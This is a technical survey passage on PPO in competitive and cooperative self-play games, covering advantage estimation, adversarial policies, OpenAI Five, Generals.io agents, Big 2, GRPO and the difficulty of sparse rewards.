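Noise in the advantage estimates is one limit on PPO in self-play. In matching pennies, the first player wins 1 if the two players' coins show the same side and loses 1 if they don't. At equilibrium the second player chooses at random, so the true advantage of playing heads is zero. But generalised advantage estimation with λ = 1 gives +1 or −1, depending on the second player's coin, even if the critic is perfect. In single-agent tasks, this noise fades as the policy becomes more deterministic. Fan and Farina (2026) point out in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that it persists in self-play because equilibrium policies stay random.

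Their remedy is a critic that estimates Q(s,a), the value of each action, and sees both players' hidden information during training. The advantage estimate becomes

$$\hat{A}_t = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t) + \sum_{l \ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\left[r_{t+l} + \gamma V(s_{t+l+1}) - Q(s_{t+l},a_{t+l})\right]$$

where V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the policy's actions. If Q is exact, every bracket is zero, and the luck of later choices drops out. On three of Rudolph and colleagues' games, this version of PPO had over 15% lower exploitability than tuned versions of PPO, PPG and MMD, for about 5% more computation.

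The entropy bonus encourages every action equally, including useless ones. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier et al., 2026) tested PPO on an existing version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player has to walk to a square on a grid to select an action, and forfeits if it reaches none in time. A strong bonus kept the policy wandering and forfeiting. Once the bonus had weakened enough for the policy to reach the squares, it was too weak to keep the policy mixing actions, and the policy settled near a single one.

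In EMAgnet, Maidment and colleagues replaced the uniform magnet with a slowly moving average of the policy's weights. As the policy stops forfeiting, the magnet does too, but it still gives probability to the other useful actions. On the grid game, EMAgnet converged within 2 million steps, while PPO with a steadily shrinking entropy bonus learned nothing for about 7 million.

EMAgnet did less well in *Footsies*, a simple fighting game in which attacks, blocks and movement counter one another in cycles. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) trained four kinds of agent with five seeds each, then used PPO to train best responses against them. EMAgnet beat both versions of ordinary PPO in direct matches, yet the best responses earned the most reward against EMAgnet. The evidence is thin, since EMAgnet differed significantly only from the agents trained against a pool of past opponents,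 and all four methods were only roughly tuned. Even so, an agent that wins more matches isn't necessarily harder to exploit.

The agents in Footsies also rarely used a special attack that requires holding the attack button for 15 steps in a row. A random policy has about a 0.001% chance of producing the sequence. Ordinary PPO learned it briefly and then lost it. McDonald and colleagues suspect that a larger entropy bonus, which helps against cycling, would make such moves even harder to learn.

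### Opponents trained to exploit

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues used PPO to search for weaknesses in simulated robots that seemed to play well. Bansal and colleagues had trained these robots, the "victims", for at least 680 million steps against randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim's policy and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent only at the end of each game.

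In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. The adversary trained to play the blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues tested a "masked" runner, which always saw the blocker in a typical starting position, whatever the blocker was doing.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
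|---|---|---|
| Normal, trained by self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

When the runner was masked so that it could not see the adversary, the adversary almost never won, so it had been winning through what the runner saw rather than by physically blocking it. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough, since blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of games. The results also form a cycle in which the adversary beats the normal runner, the normal runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the masked runner, and the masked runner beats the adversary.

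The attack's success varied. In humanoid sumo, where falling over loses the game, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did. It did much worse against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the victim observing fewer joint positions, though four-legged robots are probably also harder to topple.

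As a defence, Gleave and colleagues continued training the runner against the adversary, whose win rate fell to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary no longer played well against the normal blocker. Including games against the normal blocker largely prevented this, although that blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. But running PPO again against the retrained runners produced new adversaries that won at least as often as the first. Unlike the first, these had to trip the runner physically, so the retraining had apparently removed the original weakness.

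The victims had the right reward and earned it against their training opponents, but none of those opponents had behaved like the adversary. Training against other learning agents still seems better than training without them. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO opponents learned to beat an agent trained only in single-player mode about 99% of the time, a higher rate than against almost all the agents trained in two-player games.

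### Can self-play agents be made robust?

The victims in 2019 played worse than humans, so greater skill might have protected them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) tested this on KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained by self-play. KataGo uses tree search and doesn't train with PPO, so the results are more relevant to self-play than to PPO. The adversary needed less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won over 97% of games against it, even though amateurs could beat the adversary. Its most effective strategy was to let KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then capture it.

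Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, added positions from known attacks to training. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training the victim. The third used a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from how KataGo's network processes the board. The researchers attacked each defended program with adversaries it had not trained against.

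| Defence | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, another adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and the two that involved training on known attacks largely stopped those attacks. New variants of the ring trick still worked, though human players can easily learn to defend against all of them.

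With the network type ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. An opponent with the same weakness never exploits it, so neither side learns that it exists. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents, for example with PSRO. The evidence that this helps is still weak. PSRO was among the least successful methods in Rudolph and colleagues' tests, and Gleave and colleagues' victims could still be exploited after training against many past opponents.

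## Game agents trained with PPO

PPO has produced agents that beat the best human players at two real-time strategy games, Dota 2 and Generals.io. Berner and colleagues trained the Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five. Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, trained an agent that ranked among the top 25 Generals.io players, and a year later Straka and colleagues trained one that took first place. On a much smaller scale, Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, used a laptop to train agents for the card game.

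| | OpenAI Five | Generals.io, 2025 | Generals.io, 2026 | Big 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Win plus 20 hand-designed rewards | Win or loss plus shaping for land, army and castles | Win or loss only | Cards left at the end of the game |
| Training opponents | Current policy (80%), past versions (20%) | Three latest predecessors | Current policy | Current policy in all four seats |
| Human help | Reward design, scripted purchases | 16,320 human games to imitate, shaping | Curriculum of starting positions | Card-based input design |
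| Compute | Up to 1,536 GPUs for the updates, 180 days | One GPU, 36 hours | Four GPUs, seven days | One laptop, 7 to 13 hours |
| Result | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Top 25 on the public ladder | First in ten weekly standings | Won 43.5% of four-player games against three copies of a scripted player |

### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Heroes grow stronger by collecting gold and experience, and each team sees only the area around its own units. OpenAI Five ran five copies of one network, one for each hero on its team. Each copy chose an action about seven times a second, from 8,000 to 80,000 available actions depending on the hero.

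Berner and colleagues wanted to maximise the probability of winning, but they trained on a sum of 21 rewards. Winning gave every hero 5 points, and destroying an enemy barracks gave 6. A hero lost 1 point for dying. Each unit of gold gave 0.006 points, so 833 gold counted as much as the win. Killing an enemy hero had a reward of −0.6, but the kill also brought enough gold and experience to make the total positive. The developers chose these numbers at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game and changed them little afterwards.

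The program then subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. Without this, two copies of the same policy could both have done well by leaving each other alone to collect gold. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

$$0.6^{T/10}$$

where T is the time in minutes since the game began. After 30 minutes, a barracks is worth 1.3 points instead of 6, well below the win. Heroes become so powerful that the late game would otherwise produce most of the reward, and the policy would neglect the opening.

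A last adjustment, called *team spirit*, shares rewards among teammates. If a hero earns ρ_i and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho}$$

Suppose one hero earns 1 point and its four teammates earn nothing. At τ = 0.3 the hero receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06, while at τ = 1 all five receive 0.2. The developers cared about the fully shared reward, τ = 1, because only the team can win. But sharing everything gives each hero a noisy signal, because most of its reward depends on what the others did. In tests of early training, τ = 0 was best at the very start, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. OpenAI Five started at 0.3 and ended at 1.

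#### Where the reward and the win came apart

A reward with this many parts can't match winning exactly, and Berner and colleagues came across a case where it didn't. While debugging, they found that with 128 of its learned parameters set to zero, the network won about 55% of games against the unchanged version. The shaped reward stayed about the same. They believe training had missed this improvement because PPO optimises only the reward.

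At another stage, the heroes moved as a group of five along one of the three paths between the bases, fighting whoever they met. This earned more in the short term but less in the long term, because the team lost the resources on the other two paths. The developers then assigned heroes to paths at random and penalised them for leaving. A later test showed little benefit from this, so the agents might have stopped grouping together without it.

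Roshan, a powerful monster that guards a valuable item, posed a simpler problem. Early agents always lost to it and learned to stay away, so they would never have discovered that a stronger team can win. Berner and colleagues therefore randomised its health between zero and full so that even weak teams sometimes beat it.

They also ran a small experiment in which they removed all the rewards except those for winning and losing, and raised the effective horizon from three minutes to an hour. The agent still learned, reaching 155 on TrueSkill, a rating scale on which a random player has 0, a simple scripted player about 100 and the version that beat the world champions 254. It needed far more data than the agent with the full reward and played the opening less well. Sparse rewards may be less of a problem in Dota 2 than in most games, because computer-controlled soldiers march on both bases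 throughout, so even a match between two very weak teams probably ends with a winner.

#### Opponents and scale

In 80% of training games OpenAI Five played its current policy, and in the rest it played an older version. The program gave each stored version a score q_i and picked it with probability p_i proportional to *e* raised to that score. Each time the current policy beat version i, the score changed to

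$$q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

with η = 0.01 and N the number of stored versions. A loss left the score alone. Opponents that had become easy therefore faded out, and those that still won kept coming back. Dividing by p_i prevents a version from fading merely because the program picks it often.

Training OpenAI Five to play Dota 2 took 180 days, spread over ten months. At its peak, the system used 1,536 GPUs to update the network and more than 100,000 CPUs to run games. Each batch held between one and three million steps. Much of this training was needed because the rules, the network and the reward changed during development. When Berner and colleagues trained a new agent with the final settings from the start, it took two months and about a fifth of the compute, and the new agent won over 98% of games against the original.

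OpenAI Five hardly used PPO's ability to make several passes over each batch. In early training, using each move two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning, and using it about six times left the agent weaker than the scripted player. The final system therefore used each move about once. The developers raised reuse by running fewer games, which also made the data less varied, so these tests don't isolate the effect of reuse. But the system had enough processors to keep generating new games, so it had little need to reuse data.

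#### Match record

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost four of its five listed games against professional teams, including both games at The International, the annual world championship. It won all twelve listed games from October 2018 onward, the last two against the world champions, OG, in April 2019.

The developers then opened the agent to the public for four days, partly to see whether creative opponents could exploit it. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that players abandoned; without them, the win rate is still 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat the agent at least once. Four days of public play is a useful test, but a weaker one than training an opponent against the frozen policy, as Gleave and colleagues did with their simulated robots.

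OpenAI Five also won under restrictions. It supported 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and its matches excluded a few items that let a player control several units. Hand-written rules, rather than the policy, determined which items and abilities a hero acquired. The network received lists of positions, health and other data instead of screen images.

### Cooperative games

OpenAI Five's heroes cooperate to beat another team, but PPO also works in games where all the players are on the same side. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021), Yu and colleagues tested it on tasks that included small StarCraft battles and the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own. PPO often matched or beat methods that store old play and learn from it again, although many researchers had assumed those methods would be more efficient.

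Yu and colleagues' version, usually called multi-agent PPO, gives the critic information about the whole game during training, while each player's policy receives only that player's observations. This is legitimate because the players don't need the critic after training. Berner and colleagues gave their critic only the information available to the heroes, but thought the idea was promising for Dota 2 because it had already helped AlphaStar, a StarCraft II agent. Yu and colleagues also advised against making many passes over the same batch on hard tasks, which fits the experience with OpenAI Five.

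### Generals.io in 2025

Generals.io is much simpler than Dota 2. Two players fight over a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, and each starts with one base, called the general. Whoever captures the other's general wins. Every 50 turns, each cell a player owns produces an extra unit. Neutral castles produce units faster, but capturing one takes 40 to 50 units. Players see only their own cells and adjacent ones, and both move at the same time, every half second.

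Straka and Schmid began with *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to predict the moves in recorded human games. From 347,000 recordings they kept 16,320 that featured a highly rated player, because a small set of good games worked better than a large mixed one. After three hours of training, the clone beat mediocre players but was easy to exploit.

PPO then improved the clone by self-play against its three latest predecessors. These opponents always played their most probable move. When they drew moves at random from their probabilities, the new agent learned to punish their occasional blunders instead of playing soundly. Once a new agent won 45% of its games against the pool, it replaced the oldest member. (The threshold is below half because the new agent still drew its own moves at random. With both sides playing their most probable moves, it corresponds to about 55%.)

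To the reward for winning or losing, Straka and Schmid added γφ(s′) − φ(s) on each move from a position s to the next position s′, with

$$\phi = 0.3\,\phi_{land} + 0.3\,\phi_{army} + 0.4\,\phi_{castle}$$

Each part is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's total to the opponent's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. An agent that goes from an even position to one with φ = 0.2 receives about 0.2, and it loses the same amount if the lead disappears. Without the shaping, the agent soon settled during self-play on massing an army and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. With the shaping, it built up a material advantage and took fewer risks.

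Straka and Schmid added the components one at a time and played 2,000 games between each pair of versions.

| Version | Wins against the clone | Wins against the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Clone plus self-play | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Plus reward shaping | 73.6% | 71.9% |
| Plus pool of three opponents | 73.6% | 70.2% |

Each addition produced a version that clearly beat the one before, but the pool did not improve results against the clone. If skill lay on a single scale, as Elo ratings assume, the last version should have won about 87% of its games against the clone. Part of each improvement was therefore specific to beating agents of the same family, which is a good reason to distrust a training chart that compares an agent only with its own earlier versions.

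The final agent placed in the top 25 against humans but won only about 10% of its games against the top five. It won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, a bot that a hobbyist wrote without machine learning. It sometimes got stuck in a dead end between mountains or kept capturing castles while under attack.

### Generals.io in 2026

The second agent started from random weights, played only against its current policy, and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It did not use the human games, the shaping or the pool.

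#### Getting the first wins

On real maps the two generals start at least 17 steps apart. A random policy rarely captures the enemy's general over that distance, so games would run to the 2,048-turn limit and end with a reward of 0 for both sides.

Straka and colleagues solved this with a curriculum. Training began with the generals only 2–6 steps apart, close enough for an army moving aimlessly to reach the enemy's base by chance. The distance then widened to 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28 steps. A stage ended when the policy won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random. That is a low bar, but draws didn't count as wins, so the policy had to learn to find and capture the general. The curriculum changes the starting positions but not the reward, and by the last stage the agent is playing the real game.

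The other settings make learning depend heavily on the critic. With γ = 1, the value of a win is not discounted over time, but λ = 0.9 makes the credit window only ten moves, while the average self-play game lasts about 730 turns. With an untrained critic, a move 50 turns before the capture gets a credit of 0.005. The curriculum probably helps too, because the critic can learn to recognise nearly won positions in short games before it has to evaluate long ones. The agent's success shows that a critic can propagate a single win reward back over several hundred moves. OpenAI Five had not settled this, because it also received many other rewards.

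#### What was added to plain PPO

The coefficient of the *entropy bonus* started at 0.05 and fell gradually to about 0.006. The starting value is at the bottom of the range that worked best for Rudolph and colleagues in smaller games. Straka and colleagues also tried pulling the policy towards several simple hand-written strategies instead of towards uniform play, but saw no improvement.

*Averaged parameters* made the agent stronger at no real cost. After each iteration, the program updated a running average of the weights,

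$$\bar{\theta}_t = 0.999\,\bar{\theta}_{t-1} + 0.001\,\theta_t$$

Training continued with the latest weights θ, but the agent that played against humans used the averaged weights. For the first few thousand iterations the averaged weights were weaker, because they still contained a lot of the random starting weights. From iteration 4,000 they beat the latest weights at every checkpoint in all three large runs, by a mean of 65 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 59% of games. Near the end of training the lead was still 32 points. Straka and colleagues suspect that the averaged weights keep some of the skills against opponents that the latest policy no longer meets. If so, averaging has some of the same effect as training against a pool of past opponents, but they haven't tested this explanation.

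*Top-advantage filtering* saves time. The program trained only on the quarter of moves in each batch with the largest advantages, positive or negative. Many moves come from positions where the game is already decided, and their advantages are close to zero. With filtering, an iteration took about 9 seconds instead of 20.

In a test with five seeds per setting, keeping 25%, 50% or 75% of the moves produced agents 150 to 250 Elo points stronger after 24 hours than keeping all of them. All settings learned about equally fast per game, so the gain came from fitting more iterations into a day. The 25% setting was also the least reliable. Two of its five runs made almost no progress for 16 and 20 hours, and one of those two finished below every unfiltered run. This may be because a large advantage can reflect a critic error as easily as an important move, and the filter may mostly select errors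 before the agent wins regularly.

Straka and colleagues discarded three quarters of the data and, as with OpenAI Five, trained this agent with a single pass over the rest. This was practical because they had rewritten the game to run on a GPU, at up to 43 million turns a second. The final run used about 40 billion turns. The 2025 simulator, at its published speed of 3,500 turns a second, would have needed more than four months to play them.

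#### Results against humans

From April to June 2026, the agent played on the public ladder from an ordinary laptop, without search. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped this period and won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. Against opponents rated 100 and above, the strongest group, it won 69.6%. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, counting a few games played later that summer. It also beat Human.exe 13–0 and the 2025 agent 22–1, and its one loss was due to a connection failure.

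The evidence that the agent is stronger than any human on the ladder is good, but depends slightly on the rating method. Straka and colleagues recomputed the ratings from 173,776 games by everyone on the ladder. The agent came first under all six formulas, but under the one that gives most weight to recent games, there was a 25% chance that somebody else deserved a rating at least as high. Its best-known opponent won only 26% of their 256 games, so long practice did not reveal an easy way to beat it. As with OpenAI Five, this was a test by humans, and a trained adversary might still find a weakness.

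#### Was shaping unnecessary?

The 2026 agent also had a different type of network, a much faster simulator and almost nineteen times as many GPU-hours, so comparing the two agents can't show whether imitation and shaping hold PPO back. A fair test has to compare agents that differ only in their reward.

Straka and colleagues ran such a test with a smaller network on smaller maps. Four runs used only the win/loss reward, and four added shaping rewards for land and army. All eight used the same curriculum.

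| Training time | Average lead of shaped runs | Direct games won by shaped runs |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | About 150 Elo | 75% |
| 48 hours | About 90 Elo | 65% |

Runs with reward shaping performed slightly worse than those without it for the first 1,500 iterations, then clearly better. By 48 hours, the results varied by seed. The difference had vanished in two pairs of runs, but the shaped run still led by 152 and 219 points in the other two.

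Straka and colleagues hypothesise that the lead would shrink further with more training, and the final agent did train on roughly ten times as much play. Nobody has trained a shaped agent on that much play, so shaping may have improved the final agent further or reduced the training it needed. The win/loss agent does show that self-play without shaping doesn't inevitably end in reckless attacks. The 2025 agent probably stopped at a stage that longer training can get past.

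### Stratego

Averaging and filtering both came from work on Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces. *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information* (Sokota and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes an agent that reached superhuman play in the game. According to Straka and colleagues, this agent used magnetic mirror descent, the regularised policy gradient that Rudolph and colleagues had found to be about as good as PPO in small games.

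Straka and colleagues say their objective differs from that method's only in omitting the penalty for KL divergence from the previous policy. They left it out because it requires extra computation and training was stable without it. The Stratego result therefore supports the case for simple policy gradients in games with hidden information, but it isn't a result for plain PPO.

Researchers also disagree about tuning. Sokota and colleagues considered the exact schedules for lowering the learning rate and the entropy bonus critical. Straka and colleagues tried three combinations in Generals.io and got agents of similar strength, and they suspect that the range of values matters more than the shape of the curve. They ran each combination only once, so this evidence is weak.

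### Big 2: PPO against value-based methods

The results so far don't show whether another algorithm would have done as well with the same resources. Patwa tested this in Big 2, a card game for four players. Each player starts with 13 cards and tries to be the first to get rid of them by playing combinations that beat the previous one. Each loser scores minus the number of cards they have left, and the winner scores the total number of cards the losers have left.

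PPO's rivals were three *value-based* methods, which have no separate policy. They learn an estimate Q(s,a) for each legal action and pick the highest, apart from occasional random moves during training. They differ in what the estimate is trained to match:

- Monte Carlo Q uses the actual return at the end of the game.
- SARSA uses the estimate for the action the player took on its next turn.
- Q-learning uses the highest estimate among the actions available on the next turn.

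All four methods used the same inputs and nearly the same network, and trained for 320,000 games of self-play. Patwa then tested each agent in 1,000 games against three copies of a scripted player, so an agent as strong as the scripted player would win 25%.

| Method | Against random players | Against "Greedy" | Against "Smart" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no entropy bonus | 85.4% | 58.2% | 37.1% |
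| PPO, entropy coefficient 0.05 | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO, entropy coefficient 0.10 | 87.0% | 60.3% | 39.7% |
| Monte Carlo Q | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| SARSA | 81.0% | 44.2% | 30.6% |
| Q-learning | 79.2% | 49.8% | 27.3% |

"Greedy" always plays its weakest legal combination, and "Smart" also takes into account which cards it will have left. PPO came first against all three opponents even without an entropy bonus. Without the bonus, it often gave its most likely action a probability above 90%, even on the first play of the game, when it has the least information about the other hands.

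The size of the lead is uncertain. Each row comes from one training run, and the gap of 4.6 percentage points between basic PPO and Monte Carlo Q against Smart is only about twice what chance would produce in 1,000 games, before allowing for differences between runs. By contrast, Patwa notes that an agent called DouZero did very well in the related card game DouDizhu with Monte Carlo value learning, and that similar methods have produced strong Big 2 players after longer training and with added opponent models. Patwa argues that value-based methods need a long time to estimate the value of so many rare situations, whereas PPO can improve its play while its critic is still rough. If so, PPO would be the better choice for a small training budget, but it would remain unclear which method is better for a large one.

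Patwa also varied the training opponents. PPO won 43.5% of games against Smart after playing only its current self, 40.6% after playing earlier versions of itself, and 37.8% after playing only Smart. Patwa suggests that training against Smart alone gave the surprisingly low result because a predictable opponent keeps leading the game into the same few situations. The weak result for earlier versions is consistent with the 2026 Generals.io agent, which also did without them, but Straka and Schmid saw a gain from their pool of three. Earlier versions may mainly help an agent whose training has settled into a narrow style.

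### Where tree search leads

In chess and Go, the leading programs combine a neural network with tree search. The breakthrough was AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 (Plaat). Before each move, the program tries many continuations in its own copy of the game, spends more time on the promising ones and averages the results. Its successor AlphaZero also used the search during training. The search finds better moves than the network would alone, and the network then learns to predict them.

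PPO has no such help in training. The finished agent also plays without looking ahead, which Straka and Schmid partly blame for the armies getting stuck between mountains.

PPO is most attractive for games that are hard to search. Search needs a fast, exact model of the game, and it works best when both players see everything. A chess position offers about 35 moves and a Go position about 250, while a Dota 2 hero has thousands of available actions at every step of a much longer game. With hidden information, a program would also have to search over everything the opponent might be holding or doing. Poker programs have managed this by combining search with regret minimisation, but it is much harder than searching a chess position.

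### Language models as players

Researchers also use PPO to train language models, which read a description of the game and write their next move. The critic is then a second large network, which is expensive. A popular alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), keeps PPO's clipping and drops the critic. It plays the same starting position several times and compares the results:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

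Suppose the model attempts a puzzle eight times and solves it twice, earning a reward of 1 for each solution. The two successes get an advantage of 1.73 and the six failures −0.58. In the basic version, every move in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a blunder in a successful attempt becomes more likely. With a good critic, the blunder could have received a lower advantage than the moves that recovered from it.

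A language model has usually been trained on text about the game or similar ones, so its first attempts are more likely to reach a rare reward than those of a network that starts from random weights. But if all eight attempts at a puzzle fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that puzzle.

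## Why sparse rewards stall PPO

A batch without reward stalls PPO for much the same reason that a group of failed attempts stalls GRPO, even though PPO has a critic and assigns credit to individual moves. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) treats the problem of failed groups as a basic obstacle in training language models.

### A batch without reward

Suppose eight explorers in Cave play 128 moves each and none of them reaches the exit. All 1,024 rewards are zero, so the one-step errors contain only the critic's own estimates:

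$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

An untrained critic outputs small random numbers, so the first advantages are nonzero, but training soon shrinks them towards zero. Suppose the critic outputs the same value *c* for every square, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. With no reward, each δ is −0.01*c*, and a move far from the end of its segment gets an advantage of about −0.17*c*. The critic's training target is its old estimate plus the advantage, or about 0.83*c*. If the critic fits its targets exactly, each iteration shrinks the estimate by about 17%, and after 25 iterations about 1% is left.

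When the current policy almost never earns a reward, a critic that outputs zero everywhere is correct. Every advantage is then zero, and so is the policy gradient. More epochs, a larger learning rate or a wider clipping range can't help, because there is no policy update for them to enlarge.

When every return is zero, PPO doesn't learn which routes failed. The critic comes to predict a return of zero, so the advantage is also zero, and an agent that has entered the same dead end a thousand times remains just as likely to enter it again.

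Only the entropy bonus still acts on the policy, which therefore settles into random play and stays there. (With advantage normalisation, which magnifies the critic's leftover errors, it may drift instead.)

### The odds of a first success

Learning can start only after random play has reached the reward. Suppose the way out of Cave leads through 20 junctions with two passages each, and one wrong turn ends the episode. A random explorer gets all 20 right with probability

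$$2^{-20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

or about once in a million episodes. If a batch holds 50 episodes, the first success takes about 21,000 batches on average. Each additional junction doubles the wait.

Bad luck in sampling is only part of the problem. Suppose the program could calculate the exact policy gradient, averaged over every possible episode. With one adjustable score per passage, the gradient for the score of a correct passage would be

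$$0.5^{20} \times (1 - 0.5) \approx 0.0000005$$

A gradient step of size 1 would leave the policy practically unchanged, although the best policy would succeed every time. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*. In certain chain problems, the gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain even when the policy is far from optimal, so a tiny gradient doesn't show that a policy is nearly optimal.

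### Why a first success can fade

After the first success, every correct turn on the recorded route has a positive advantage. With ε = 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise a turn's probability by more than 20% in one iteration. The table shows the best case, in which the probability of every correct turn rises by the full 20%.

| Successful iterations so far | Probability of each correct turn | Chance of getting all 20 right |
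|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1 in 710 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1 in 19 |

Success soon becomes frequent once it repeats, but the second success is still about 550 batches away at 50 episodes per batch. PPO discards the successful episode after a few epochs, and the batches in between contain no evidence that the route works. The critic had begun to predict some reward along the route, but it now trains on returns of zero and lowers its estimates. The entropy bonus pulls the turn probabilities back towards 0.5, and updates for other squares change the weights that the route depends on. If these effects undo the gain before the second success, the explorer again has a one-in-a-million chance per episode.

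Rare actions have a further disadvantage. Suppose a single action earns the reward, but the policy chooses it with probability 0.001. Raising it to 0.5 in steps of 20% requires *n* iterations, where

$$0.001 \times 1.2^n \ge 0.5, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 500}{\ln 1.2} \approx 34.1$$

That makes 35 iterations, and the explorer has to take the action in each one. If it passes the relevant square five times per batch, the first such iteration comes after about 200 batches. Later waits are shorter because the action becomes more probable, but the total is still about 1,200 batches, assuming no gains are lost in between. With the clipping range of 0.1 that Schulman and colleagues used at the start of their Atari runs, the number of rewarded iterations needed rises from 35 to 66.

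Clipping limits the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, so unlikely actions have less room to change. An action with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1 in one iteration, while one with probability 0.001 can gain only 0.0002. A limit on KL divergence would allow the rare action a much larger increase. With two actions, moving one from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a divergence of about 0.02, and the same divergence would allow a rise from 0.001 to 0.024. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) therefore adapts the clipping range to a KL limit, which gives unlikely actions more room.

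The figure of 35 is a guide to the pace, not a minimum. Clipping doesn't keep ratios within the range, so a rare action's probability can rise faster than that. It can also fall faster, because clipping doesn't limit the change in batches where the action doesn't appear.

### Finding a reward and keeping it

The test game DeepSea isolates this difficulty. In the standard version, from Osband and colleagues' *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a diver starts at the top left of a square grid and sinks one row per move while steering left or right. The treasure, worth a reward of 1, is in the bottom right corner, and the diver reaches it only by steering right on every move. Adding a row and a column makes a diver steering at random about half as likely to reach it.

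*Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) compared PPO on this game with A2C, deep Q-learning (DQN) and Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search. Each method had 15 runs of about 12,000 episodes at every depth. A run counted as solved if its average return over the last fifth of training was at least 0.495. The table shows the number of solved runs, with the number of runs that had any positive logged return in brackets.

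| Depth | PPO | A2C | DQN | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 (12) | 15 (15) | 15 (15) | 15 (15) |
| 10 | 4 (6) | 15 (15) | 14 (14) | 13 (14) |
| 12 | 2 (2) | 11 (13) | 11 (13) | 12 (12) |
| 14 | 1 (1) | 0 (7) | 4 (5) | 2 (4) |
| 16 | 0 (0) | 0 (2) | 0 (3) | 0 (0) |

PPO solved most of its runs only at depth 8, while the other three methods solved most of theirs up to depth 12. Nearly every PPO run that logged a positive return also solved the game, which suggests that PPO's main problem was finding the treasure. But the log has an entry only every 40 iterations. At depth 10, a diver who kept playing at random would reach the treasure at least a dozen times in 12,000 episodes, yet nine of the 15 PPO runs logged no positive return. Those runs may have found the treasure briefly and lost it between entries, or stopped playing at random early on.

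Luo ran a second experiment that recorded every visit to the treasure, to distinguish agents that never found it from agents that found it but didn't keep returning. The experiment covered A2C, DQN, Disco103 and a random player, but not PPO. The table shows the share of runs that reached the treasure at least once, with 15 runs for A2C and DQN and 100 for the random player.

| Depth | Random player | A2C | DQN |
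|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| 14 | 75% | 80% | 33% |
| 16 | 32% | 33% | 20% |

A2C found the treasure about as often as the random player did. The random player's results fit the 100%, 77% and 31% that chance predicts if the game needs one fewer correct choice than its depth. At depth 14, A2C reached the treasure in 12 of 15 runs, but its average success at the end of training was zero, so finding the reward was not enough. A2C is the algorithm in the comparison most similar to PPO, since both learn on-policy and discard their data. PPO therefore probably has the same weakness.

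DQN stores its last 100,000 moves and keeps learning from them. With Luo's settings, it uses each stored move about eight times, compared with four for PPO, but spreads those uses over much of the run. In the first experiment, DQN solved four of its five depth-14 runs that logged a positive return, while A2C solved none of its seven. This fits the argument that a first success fades once its data are gone, but the numbers are small and DQN and A2C differ in many other ways.

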